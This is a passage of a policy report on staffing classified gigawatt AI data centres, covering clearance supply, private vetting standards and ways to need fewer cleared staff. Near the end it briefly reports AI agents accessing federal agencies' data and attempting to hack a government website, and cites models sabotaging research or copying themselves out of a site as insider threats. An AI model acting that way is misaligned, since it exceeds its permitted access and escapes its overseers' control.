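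Vendors could tell their staff to remove clearances from their profiles, but vendors also use those profiles to hire. *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* (Kyzer, 2026) argues that agencies need to recognise the risk without making it harder to recruit. A reasonable compromise is to let staff mention a clearance but ask them to leave out the customer, the site, the compartments and the systems they work on.

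### Protecting a site's own staff list

The staff list for a classified AI site would be far smaller than OPM's databases and in some ways more useful to a spy. The earlier central estimate was that about 150 employees at a gigawatt cluster would work with the model's weights or the management networks, few enough for an intelligence service to research one by one. With the rota, it would also know who works nights, who works together and who is on call alone.

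The vendor can reduce the damage from a breach by keeping fewer records. It has to hold some for the government, but it can decide how many copies exist and who sees them.

| Record | Who needs to see it | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Photo and permitted zones | Guards, for one person at a time | Don't show clearance levels or home addresses |
| Clearance levels and compartments | Facility security officer | Keep apart from the badge system |
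| Copies of clearance questionnaires | Security officer, during the review | Delete once the rules allow |
| Named shift rota | Shift managers and the people on it | Show only the next few weeks |
| Entry and exit logs | Security investigators | Move old logs to storage with no network connection |

Old logs are worth keeping because, if somebody steals a drive, investigators may need to know who was in the hall six months earlier. But almost nobody needs to search them on an ordinary day.

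Separate storage helps only if the accounts and networks are separate too. OPM's intruder moved from one agency's network into another's data centre by gaining more powerful logins. At an AI site, if one administrator can open the badge system, the payroll and the clearance records, an intruder who steals that administrator's password could reach all three. Different people should run them, and payroll could use staff numbers in place of job titles and zones. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but an intruder with a valid login can read whatever the login's owner can.

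Suppliers need the same rules, since the OPM intruder came in through a contractor's account. A cooling company may need to submit its own mechanics' names, but it doesn't need an account that displays everyone else's. Every remote login should require a physical key or card as well as a password. The vendor should also set an alarm for large downloads, though this is less useful than it would have been at OPM, because a list of 1,100 names fits in one small file and an employee could photograph it from a screen.

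The vendor should avoid building a central database of fingerprints for the gate if it can. Each badge can instead carry its holder's fingerprint data on a chip, and the gate's scanner can check the holder's finger against it. A lost badge then puts only one person's data at risk.

Some names will get out anyway, so staff should know what a recruitment approach looks like. The usual signs are a consulting firm with no history, high pay for a short report, a quick move to a private messaging app, and increasingly specific questions about work. Staff also need an easy way to report a message without looking guilty for answering it. One report can protect many people, because a recruiter who writes to one technician has probably written to others on the same shift.

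If the whole list leaks, the vendor can issue new badges within days, but clearing a replacement for each of the 540 people would take eight months or more. The current staff will therefore have to keep working at the site while a foreign service knows who they are. The vendor should warn them as soon as it confirms the theft. It should agree on the wording with its government customer before the site opens, to avoid a 50-day delay while they decide what to tell staff.

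## Comparing the cleared people needed with those available

If the customer requires clearances only in the inner zones, a gigawatt AI cluster needs between 160 and 900 cleared people, with a central estimate of 540. Millions of Americans hold clearances, but most of them do other kinds of work, and many live far from the places where companies build gigawatt sites.

### Who the 5.5 million are

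The Department of War counts 5.5 million people as eligible, but fewer than half of them are in access, meaning that they are using their clearances. ClearanceJobs reports that the eligible group grew from about 4.6 million in fiscal 2021 while the number in access barely changed. Nearly all the growth was therefore among people who weren't using their clearances, and there are now more than 3 million of them.

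The Performance Accountability Council attributes the recent growth to hiring in the military and federal law enforcement. The count also includes people who have left, but their number is unpublished. According to the Congressional Research Service, a senior defence official told Congress in March 2023 that more than 3.6 million people with clearances worked for the defence department in some capacity. The department's count had reached 4.6 million two years earlier, so it may include a million or more people who have left.

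The four intelligence agencies missing from the count are the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Their staff are probably among the people best suited to a Top Secret site, since many already have SCI access and have taken a polygraph.

ClearanceJobs calls the people who are eligible but not in access "one of the largest untapped talent pools" in national security. It argues that employers often have trouble matching cleared people to jobs even when there are enough of them, and it wants a "Clearance Ready Reserve" to keep in touch with this group. The idea makes sense for Secret jobs, but the last official count suggests that far fewer people are available for Top Secret jobs.

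### The last official count of Top Secret holders

ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 1,384,060 people eligible for Top Secret on 1 October 2019. ODNI combined three government databases, including the one the intelligence agencies use, and removed duplicates. The count became public only after the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, filed a freedom-of-information request, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021).

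| Top Secret holders, October 2019 | In access | Eligible, not in access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government employees and military | 605,579 | 105,825 | 711,404 |
| Contractors | 472,576 | 24,695 | 497,271 |
| Employer type not recorded | 173,803 | 1,582 | 175,385 |
| Total | 1,251,958 | 132,102 | 1,384,060 |

About 90 percent of the people who were eligible but not in access had only a Secret or Confidential clearance. Among contractors with a Top Secret clearance, 95 percent were already using it. Fewer than 25,000 nationwide, across all occupations, had one they were not using. That number has probably grown since then, but nobody has published a newer breakdown.

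*Security Clearance Guide 2026* (Jones, 2026), published on a recruitment site, gives a later figure of 1.26 million for the end of fiscal 2023. It cites an ODNI annual report released in February 2024, but no such report appears to be public, so the figure is unverified. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2019 edition was still the latest available in October 2023. The figure is also close to the 1.25 million people who were in access in 2019, so it may be the old number relabelled.

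Either figure gives nearly the same answer, because the number of Top Secret holders changes slowly. It was 1.36 million in late 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016), and 1.33 million in 2018. The total for all clearance levels fell much more, from 5.1 million in 2013 to 4.2 million in 2015, though much of that drop came from the Defense Department correcting its databases.

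Errors in the underlying data are a bigger worry. GAO checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population in 2024 and found 14 inaccurate and another 10 incomplete. Nine of the 14 were off by at least half. Agencies had to enter the same number in two places on ODNI's form, and five of the seven entered different numbers. Some of these errors in individual agencies' figures may cancel out in a national total, but 1.38 million is still only a rough guide to the number of Top Secret holders today.

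### New clearances each year

Overbaugh reported 142,800 Top Secret investigations for fiscal 2025, about a tenth of the number of Top Secret holders in 2019. At that rate, the government could replace all of them in roughly ten years.

The number of newly cleared people was probably a little lower, because the investigations included some of the last periodic reinvestigations and a few applicants failed. But DCSA's figure also leaves out people whom the intelligence agencies investigated themselves. ODNI's count of 347,846 Top Secret approvals in fiscal 2019 can't be used here because it combines new clearances with renewals.

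### One, ten and fifty gigawatts

The next table compares the inner-zone headcounts with the 1.38 million Top Secret holders and the 142,800 yearly investigations. It treats ten gigawatts as ten separate sites. The investigations column assumes the worst case, in which vendors fill every post in a single year with newly sponsored people. The last column assumes that 15 percent of the staff leave each year.

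| Capacity | Headcount case | Cleared staff | Share of Top Secret holders | Share of a year's investigations | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | Low | 160 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 24 |
| 1 GW | Central | 540 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 81 |
| 1 GW | High | 900 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 135 |
| 10 GW | Low | 1,600 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 240 |
| 10 GW | Central | 5,400 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 810 |
| 10 GW | High | 9,000 | 0.7% | 6.3% | 1,350 |
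| 50 GW | Low | 8,000 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 1,200 |
| 50 GW | Central | 27,000 | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4,050 |
| 50 GW | High | 45,000 | 3.3% | 31.5% | 6,750 |

Amazon plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for the US government, at a cost of up to $50 billion. Part of that capacity will go to GovCloud, which handles unclassified data. Fifty gigawatts would equal almost forty programmes of that size. Building that much would make sense only if the government decided to treat a large part of the country's AI computing as classified.

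If the customer wants everyone on site cleared, staffing fifty gigawatts would require 55,000 cleared people in the central case and 87,500 in the high case. Those totals equal 39 percent and 61 percent of the number of investigations in a year.

Nobody has published a turnover rate for cleared data centre staff, so the 15 percent is an assumption. In ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026), a survey of cleared workers, 18 percent of respondents had been with their employer for less than a year, which suggests 15 percent is about right. If turnover were 30 percent, fifty gigawatts of capacity would require 8,100 replacements a year in the central case, equal to 5.7 percent of Top Secret investigations. Many people who leave a vendor take another cleared job, so the country would need to clear fewer new people than the vendors hire.

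Based on these numbers, clearances probably won't prevent the government from running such clusters. Even fifty gigawatts looks manageable if vendors build it over several years. If they opened ten gigawatts a year for five years, in the fifth year they would hire 5,400 people for new sites and replace about 3,600 who left existing ones. Those 9,000 applications would be 6.3 percent of DCSA's Top Secret workload.

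Between October 2018 and October 2019, the number of Top Secret holders rose by 56,000, about twice the central estimate of 27,000 needed for fifty gigawatts. The government was working through a large backlog at the time, so the rise doesn't prove that it could do the same whenever it liked, but it does show that adding 27,000 holders would not be unusual.

### From 1.4 million people to a few hundred recruits

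The national shares are misleading for a vendor that wants people who already hold clearances. Suppose it needs them for a Top Secret site in Texas. No official figures cover the occupations of cleared people, so the following estimate relies partly on guesses.

Cleared people include pilots, linguists, accountants and infantry officers. We assume that 5 percent of all cleared people could run servers, networks or storage, or could learn to within a few months.

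In the ClearanceJobs survey, 38 percent of respondents lived in Virginia, Maryland or the District of Columbia. Only 7 percent lived in Texas, 2 percent in New Mexico and 1 percent in Indiana, three states where companies are building gigawatt sites. Builders choose places with plenty of power and land, while cleared people have settled near the agencies that employ them. We assume that one in ten cleared people outside Texas would move there.

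In the same survey, 78 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to change jobs within a year. Far fewer actually do, so the estimate instead uses the 18 percent who had joined their employer in the past year.

**Competing employers.** Assume the vendor hires one in five of the suitable people who change jobs.

| Step | Share that remains | People |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret holders | | 1,384,000 |
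| Suitable trade | 5% | 69,200 |
| Live in Texas or would move there | 16% | 11,300 |
| Change jobs in a given year | 18% | 2,000 |
| Join this vendor | 20% | 400 |

The vendor could hire about 400 cleared people a year and would take 16 months to find 540. A polygraph requirement would slow hiring a lot. A quarter of the survey's respondents had a current polygraph, while 55 percent held a Top Secret or intelligence agency clearance. If everyone with a polygraph was in that group, about 45 percent of its members had one. The vendor could then hire only about 180 people a year who already had both the clearance and the polygraph, and would need three years to find 540.

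If the same site were near Washington, the vendor could hire about 1,100 people a year, or 500 with a polygraph. It would probably win a smaller share of candidates there, because many agencies and contractors compete for the same people.

The survey is the best public source for these shares, but its sample isn't random. Contractors made up 68 percent of respondents, and people who use a job site may be more willing to move than other cleared workers. Both factors probably make the estimate a little too optimistic.

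#### The assumptions that matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the Texas site, without a polygraph requirement.

| Assumption | Range | Time to hire everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's share of suitable job changers | 1 in 20 to 1 in 3 | 5.3 to 0.8 years |
| Cleared staff needed | 160 to 900 | 0.4 to 2.2 years |
| Top Secret holders with a suitable trade | 2% to 10% | 3.3 to 0.7 years |
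| People who change jobs each year | 10% to 30% | 2.4 to 0.8 years |
| People elsewhere who would move to Texas | 5% to 25% | 1.9 to 0.7 years |

How well the vendor competes with other employers makes the biggest difference, and it is one of the few listed factors that money can change. For the national shares, the number of gigawatts matters most, followed by the headcount per site. Using the unsupported figure of 1.26 million instead of 1.38 million would raise the fifty-gigawatt share only from 2.0 to 2.1 percent.

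Competition gets much worse when several sites open at once. On the same assumptions, about 12,500 Top Secret holders with a suitable trade change jobs each year nationwide. Sites totalling ten gigawatts would need 5,400 of them, or 43 percent. Fifty gigawatts of sites would need more than twice as many as change jobs in a year. At that scale, vendors can't staff their sites by hiring from each other and from defence contractors, so most of the workforce has to be newly cleared.

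For a single site, it works well to hire some people who are already cleared and get clearances for others. The Texas vendor could hire 270 cleared people in about eight months, and getting Top Secret clearances for another 270 takes about the same time on average.

#### What the competition pays

Vendors compete with desk jobs as well as with each other. In the ClearanceJobs survey, cleared IT workers averaged $82,753 in their first two years and $147,300 with at least ten years' experience. Amazon's hardware technicians in Maryland earn between $69,000 and $121,000 before overtime. That is attractive to a beginner, but an experienced technician can often earn more elsewhere without working nights.

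Respondents with a counterintelligence polygraph earned an average of $148,128, nearly $30,000 more than those without a polygraph. Some of that gap reflects seniority and the high salaries around Washington, but a vendor would probably still have to pay considerably more for polygraphed staff.

Anyone else who builds a classified cluster will probably compete mainly with Amazon for cleared staff. Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts would need about 700 cleared people in the central case if all of it were classified. A single new gigawatt site would have to fill more than three times as many posts as the 148 Top Secret vacancies Amazon had in May 2026.

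### Electricians and cooling mechanics

The skilled trades are a separate problem because few tradespeople have ever needed a clearance. The United States had about 821,000 electricians in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. Two-thirds worked for electrical and wiring contractors and 3 percent for the government.

Nobody publishes the number of cleared electricians, but employment data allow a rough upper estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 6.4 million construction and extraction workers, or 4.1 percent of national employment, which implies 156 million jobs in total. The 1.38 million Top Secret holders are about 0.9 percent of that. If electricians were as likely as the average worker to have a Top Secret clearance, about 7,300 would have one. The true number is probably lower, since most electricians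 work on ordinary buildings.

In the central case, a gigawatt site has about 300 people in its power and cooling plant. Suppose half are electricians and the customer wants everyone cleared. Ten gigawatts would then need 1,500 electricians, a fifth of all those with a Top Secret clearance. Fifty gigawatts would need 7,500, more than hold that clearance. Cooling mechanics are a smaller trade, so vendors would probably run out of them sooner.

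Vendors can avoid this shortage by sponsoring electricians who don't yet have clearances. The 7,500 are less than 1 percent of all electricians and about a tenth of the 72,700 openings that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects each year. Pay should help, since Amazon's power and cooling technicians in San Antonio start at about $77,000, while the median electrician earned $63,190 in 2025 and the median heating and cooling mechanic $61,010. The Amazon technicians don't need a clearance when they join.

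Training takes much longer than vetting. An electrician's apprenticeship lasts four or five years, compared with about eight months for a Top Secret clearance. A vendor that needs staff quickly therefore needs people who already know the trade. Veterans can also help, because military experience can shorten the apprenticeship.

Server technicians are harder to count because the government's occupational statistics have no separate category for data centre technicians, who are spread across computer support, network support and equipment repair. They need less training than electricians, and Amazon's willingness to train cleared people from scratch suggests that a shortage would be easier to fix.

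### If construction crews needed clearances

If a customer required clearances for construction crews, which normally don't need them, building the sites would become a bigger vetting problem than running them. A crew of 5,000 would use 3.5 percent of a year's Top Secret investigations. Ten such crews working at the same time would use 35 percent, and fifty would use 175 percent. The real demand would be higher because trades come and go during a project, so the total number of workers is well above the peak crew size.

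A Secret clearance would be easier to get, but still impractical for the building crews. Fifty crews would total 250,000 people, equal to 59 percent of the number of Secret-level investigations that Overbaugh reported for fiscal 2025. Many builders would also finish their part of the job before their clearance arrived.

Builders without clearances still add to the number of cleared people needed, because cleared watchers monitor them. At one watcher for every 50 builders, fifty partly open sites would need 5,000 temporary watchers, which adds almost a fifth to the central requirement of 27,000 cleared people.

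The crews also compete with the finished sites for electricians. If 30 percent of each crew were electricians, fifty crews would employ 75,000 at once, about 9 percent of the country's electricians. A shortage of electricians would delay commercial data centres as much as classified ones, so it is hard to blame on the clearance system.

### AI researchers

A vendor can replace one competent server technician with another, but it can't easily replace the people who know how to train a frontier model, and many of them couldn't get a clearance. Comparing the tiny number of AI researchers at a leading lab with the 1.38 million cleared people is therefore useless.

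Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so it doesn't measure the share without US citizenship. The labs don't publish what share of their researchers are citizens.

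Suppose a lab has 300 researchers who would need to work with a model inside a Top Secret cluster, and half are not US citizens. Those 150 would be ineligible for a clearance. If a third of the citizens have close relatives or other strong ties abroad, another 50 may face a long investigation. Only the remaining 100 could expect a clearance in about the average time. To have 300 researchers inside the cluster that soon, the lab would need a team of 900 with the same mix of backgrounds.

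The delay for people with foreign ties is an old problem. According to a 2016 ODNI report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, intelligence agencies had trouble quickly clearing people with "unique or critical skills" because they often had foreign associations that took time to investigate. ODNI's example was language ability, but the same reasoning applies to AI researchers.

The exceptions for non-citizens would rarely help. The limited access authorization covers information only up to Secret. The Congressional Research Service explains that the executive order behind it also requires that the government can properly investigate the previous ten years of the person's life. For a researcher who moved from Beijing four years ago, American investigators would have to check six years in China. Many elite researchers began their careers there, and Khawam and Schnabel cite a separate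 count in which 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China.

The lab also can't solve this by starting early, as it can with technicians. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, and getting permanent residence can take years too.

Anthropic was briefly subject to a similar rule in June 2026. The Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Khawam and Schnabel also relay a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. A clearance requirement would exclude more people, because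 export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens and clearance rules don't.

The effect on a classified cluster depends on what the customer uses it for. If the cluster only runs finished models, the researchers can stay outside, much as the developers of a cloud service do now, and a few cleared specialists can handle problems inside. If the customer wants to train a new frontier model there, the researchers need to monitor the training and examine the results, so the customer should ask the lab how many of its key researchers are US citizens before counting technicians.

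## Reducing the number of clearances needed

The central estimate of 540 cleared people for a gigawatt cluster assumes that everyone in the inner zones needs a clearance and that the site runs much like today's classified cloud regions. An AI company that only wants to protect its own models can vet its staff itself, because its site holds no classified information. People with access to a government customer's classified data do need clearances, but the customer can pay for a design that requires fewer such people or help them get cleared sooner.

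### Private vetting in five levels

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out a detailed plan for private vetting. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale RAND published in 2024. The draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A nonprofit task force wrote it with help from security staff at AI labs, including OpenAI's security chief, though the contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

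The standard gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the people who look after a model's weights.

| Level | Screening | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months | Non-disclosure agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
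| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Also give notice of travel and accept two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Also follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

The form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the employer checks the answers against sources a private company may lawfully use. Monitoring also gets stricter at higher levels. At the two lowest levels, the employer runs periodic criminal checks and audits accounts, while at SenL-5 it closely watches what people do on restricted systems.

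At a gigawatt site, most of the 540 people who would otherwise need a clearance would need SenL-5, the highest of the five private levels. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a "Red Zone" without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Red Zones cover all the protected hardware and every place where staff can log in to it, including offices in other cities. Hall technicians would therefore need SenL-5, and so would a researcher at a terminal in San Francisco.

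A company that avoids the government's clearance process needs no sponsor and can consider people who aren't US citizens, although the task force hasn't settled how to screen them to an equal standard. The task force also wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average, so a lab that relied on clearances would have to start the process before it decided to switch.

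Private vetting creates more work later. Rescreening 540 people every 13 months means about ten cases a week, nearly five times as many as the questionnaires the same staff would submit under the government's five-year rule.

#### The authors' doubt

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be good enough for SL5. An employer can confirm a degree or find an unpaid debt but can't search intelligence files. A candidate prepared by a foreign intelligence service may have excellent references and no debts. The draft relies on two-person approval for sensitive operations partly to make up for this weakness.

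The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the standard on 4 June. Its *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, a later wording of the screening rule, describes two ways to vet people at the highest levels. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides. This would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law. The other is the private system, which labs could use on their own, though it would work much better if the government shared information.

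#### Lighter versions

Khawam and Schnabel propose a lighter system for labs with foreign staff. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons knowledge would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

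The contacts review comes from US arms-export rules. It covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials or citizens, and business ties. Nationality alone doesn't exclude anyone. A lab could probably introduce the review faster than the SL5 levels, but it would offer less protection against a well-prepared agent.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also recommends clearance-like systems inside labs. Under its proposal, companies would employ facility security officers, as defence contractors do, and assess finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, drug use, employment and social media together.

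Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has already hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and warns that states could pressure employees after they join, which hiring checks cannot prevent.

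Another worry is what staff can access once they are inside. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information in response to an alleged attempt to record at OpenAI.

### What the law lets an employer ask

A private employer can't simply copy the government's process. Khawam and Schnabel single out California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act because most frontier labs are headquartered there. Under the act, an employer that has an outside firm prepare an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get written permission. The candidate can also request a copy of the report.

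The last rule protects people from losing a job over someone else's mistake, but it causes difficulty if the report raises a suspicion of espionage. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with the candidate.

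Thiergart and colleagues do not settle how far companies can monitor staff in California and Illinois. California's privacy law gives employees rights over the data their employer collects about them. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, whether at the gates of a secure site or during vetting.

Federal law limits private vetting in every state. A 1988 act bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, so a private system can't include the polygraph that many Top Secret sites require. Employers also generally can't reject permanent residents for lacking citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. A lab that copied the clearance rules and hired only citizens for its own site could therefore break the law.

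State limits probably matter more for researchers than for technicians. The gigawatt sites in Texas, New Mexico and Indiana are outside California and Illinois, while many of the people who train the models work in San Francisco.

### Government checks without a clearance

As RAND's guide for applicants explains, agencies already vet people for public trust jobs without giving them clearances. Agencies could run a similar check on the staff of a private AI site.

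Nuclear power is a closer precedent, because private companies run most US reactors. Before a worker may enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort, federal rules require the operator to check the worker's identity, criminal record and credit history and to arrange a psychological assessment. The FBI checks the worker's fingerprints against its records. Most of these workers don't need a security clearance.

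In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, cites the nuclear rules as a precedent for changing employment law for AI staff. Nevo wants DCSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design screening for people with access to sensitive AI systems. The screening would have to balance security against hiring speed.

#### Memorandum 11

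The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gives agencies a basis for helping AI companies vet personnel. It requires the Department of War, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, or by 3 October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", threat intelligence, joint exercises and better security for data centres, but an agency could comply without helping with vetting.

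The memorandum also gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to prepare a roadmap for the government's access to advanced computing. It says the roadmap should include commissioning AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". These facilities could eventually solve the sponsorship problem, because each would have a government customer. But the memorandum doesn't specify how many there should be or provide money for them.

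Officials don't have to publish the roadmap or announce the partnerships, so they could meet the deadlines without the public knowing. A vendor can't plan its staffing around the roadmap or the partnerships until an agency offers specific terms.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could help with vetting by checking a lab's employees against government files, keeping the sensitive findings, and sending the lab only a recommendation about access. This would ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules. They also suggest that Congress could override those rules only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

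The lab would learn things that no private investigator could tell it, and its foreign researchers could stay. But a researcher might lose access because of a mistake in a file that neither they nor their employer could see, so AI staff would need some protection similar to the hearings that defence contractors' employees can demand. A favourable answer also has limits, because the government's files may contain very little about someone who moved to the United States three years ago.

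*AI Security Priorities* suggests that the NSA's AI Security Center could share unclassified information about how foreign states target lab staff. Security officers could then warn employees about a new kind of fake job offer, for example, without anyone needing a clearance.

A common standard might also avoid a commercial problem. Nevo argues that a company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. If the signatories applied the same vetting rules, none would lose candidates to a less demanding signatory, though they could still lose them to companies outside the agreement.

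### Fewer people in the halls

None of this removes the need for clearances at a site with classified data, so the customer has to reduce the number of people who need access. Server halls have the most scope for cuts because they account for 350 of the 540 people in the central case.

#### Letting broken machines wait

The central estimate includes 195 employees to fill 40 hall posts day and night. If the site kept 40 technicians on duty during a 12-hour day but only eight at night, it would need 117 employees and save 78 clearances. The eight could work in pairs and deal with leaks and other emergencies, while ordinary faults waited until morning. A fault that occurred at a random time would wait about three hours longer on average.

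The cost depends on how much equipment stands idle:

idle chips = repairs a day × chips out of service per repair × extra days of waiting

The next table uses the central estimate of 138 repairs a day and spreads a price of $30,000 per chip over four years. A fault may take an eight-chip server or a whole 36-chip rack out of service.

| Repair schedule | Average extra wait | Yearly cost, one server out | Yearly cost, whole rack out |
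|---|---|---|---|
| Days only | 3 hours | $1.0 million | $4.7 million |
| One visit a day | 12 hours | $4.1 million | $18.6 million |
| One visit a week | 3.5 days | $29 million | $130 million |

At $95,000 each, the 78 employees would cost $7.4 million a year, so in both cases a site without ordinary night repairs saves money and needs fewer clearances. Such a site needs a few spare machines to replace failed ones. Even if every fault disabled a whole rack, only about 0.1 percent of the chips would be idle on average.

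Weekly visits are a poor option because the site would need a larger crew to do the same amount of repair work. A week's faults would still take about 1,930 hours to repair, so fixing them in one ten-hour day would take roughly 190 people. Most of them would have nothing to repair for the other six days.

Leaving failed machines in place permanently would be worse. At the central failure rate, the site would lose 6 percent of its chips in the first month. The idea works better for ordinary servers. Microsoft sealed 864 of them in a cylinder on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and they failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. Microsoft thought the nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping the equipment might explain the difference. AI servers run hotter and have far more connections, so they may not see the same result.

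#### Swapping racks and trays

A technician can also finish sooner by replacing a whole server tray or rack and leaving the diagnosis to a workshop. If a swap took half an hour of labour and the original repair took two hours, the repair work in the halls would need 14 employees instead of 56. The saving of 42 is an upper limit, because a site that wants two people nearby at all times has to employ them however quickly they work.

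Removing a tray for repair is usually better than removing a whole rack. Removing a rack to fix one chip takes 35 healthy chips out of service, and a liquid-cooled rack is heavy and has coolant connections. The workshop reduces the number of clearances needed only if uncleared people can work there, which means keeping drives out of the tray. Other parts can also retain data, so the customer would have to approve a procedure for erasing or destroying those parts before a tray left the hall.

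#### Robots and AI agents

Robots may eventually swap server parts. Tape libraries have used robot arms for decades, but those arms only move identical cartridges between fixed slots, while a server technician handles cables, coolant hoses and a wide variety of parts. No operator appears to have published how many hall technicians its robots have replaced, so it is too early for a customer to plan on fewer technicians. Robots also add visitors to the site, because their manufacturers' engineers have to service them.

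AI agents are better suited to keyboard work. An agent inside the site could read logs, restart failed jobs and prepare a report for the engineer on duty. The central estimate includes 16 round-the-clock posts in the zone with access to weights and management networks. If agents handled enough routine work to halve that number, the site would need 39 fewer of the cleared people who are among the hardest to find.

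An AI agent with an administrator's powers is also an insider. Thiergart and colleagues list models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the site among the threats, but their draft doesn't yet include measures designed for them. In September 2026, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from two federal agencies and tried to hack an Education Department website. A cautious customer would let agents recommend most changes but require two people to approve anything involving the weights. Those people would still need to understand the system, so even if the site needs fewer staff, they can't be much less skilled.

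#### Hardware that hides the weights

The biggest possible saving comes from changing what a hall technician can reach. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want, the weights are encrypted everywhere except inside the AI chip:

1. Encrypted data arrives at the server, whose main processor can't read it.
2. The chip proves that it is genuine and runs only approved, digitally signed code.
3. It decrypts the data internally and does the calculation.
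4. It encrypts the results again before anything leaves, including data for other chips.

A technician who took a drive or tapped a cable would get only encrypted data. The chip also needs protection against physical tampering, because the data inside it is readable during the calculation.

The draft standard adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. A model with two trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at one byte each. At one megabyte a second, copying it out would take 23 days even if the thief used the connection's entire capacity. The draft doesn't set a speed because the right one depends on the size of the model.

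If a government customer accepted that technicians had no opportunity to learn anything classified, most of the 350 hall staff might not need clearances. About 190 people would still need them, including the equipment makers' engineers. The customer might refuse, because encryption doesn't stop someone from planting a device or breaking equipment. Thiergart and colleagues themselves still want SenL-5 vetting for anyone who enters the halls without an escort.

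The chips aren't ready either. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of these protections, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Approved operations might also leak data when an attacker combines them in an unexpected order. Customers have to request new features before the manufacturer finishes designing the chip, so this would help sites that use a future generation of chips more than a site that opens next year.

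| Change | Cleared people saved, out of 540 | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hall technicians at night instead of 40 | 78 | Other night work that can't wait |
| Half-hour swaps instead of two-hour repairs | Up to 42 | Data left in removed parts |
| AI agents take over half the round-the-clock operator posts | 39 | Lack of trust in the agents |
| Hall technicians can't read the weights | Up to 350 | No suitable chips; fear of sabotage |

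These are calculations, and no classified site has reported measured savings from any of the four. Together, the first three would save at most 159 people, or 29 percent, and probably fewer because some of the savings overlap.

### Clearing people faster

A customer that still needs several hundred cleared people can try to shorten the wait. ClearanceJobs has proposed a reserve program that would keep in touch with people who are eligible for a clearance but no longer use one. The government would have to run it, because companies may not stockpile cleared staff. Members could agree to stay in continuous vetting and list their trade and where they are willing to work.

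In 2019 about 132,000 people were eligible for access to Top Secret information but did not currently have it. If 5 percent had a suitable trade and 16 percent of those lived in Texas or would move there, a Texas site could draw on about 1,100 candidates. Hiring one in five would fill about 215 of the 540 posts. This would help the first site, but far fewer candidates would remain for a second.

The checks would be cheap. Monitoring all 132,000 people would cost about $5.5 million a year at the $42 per person that DCSA once charged for its basic service, plus the cost of following up alerts. The list itself is the greater risk, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained it would learn who has a clearance, what they can do and whether they are looking for work.

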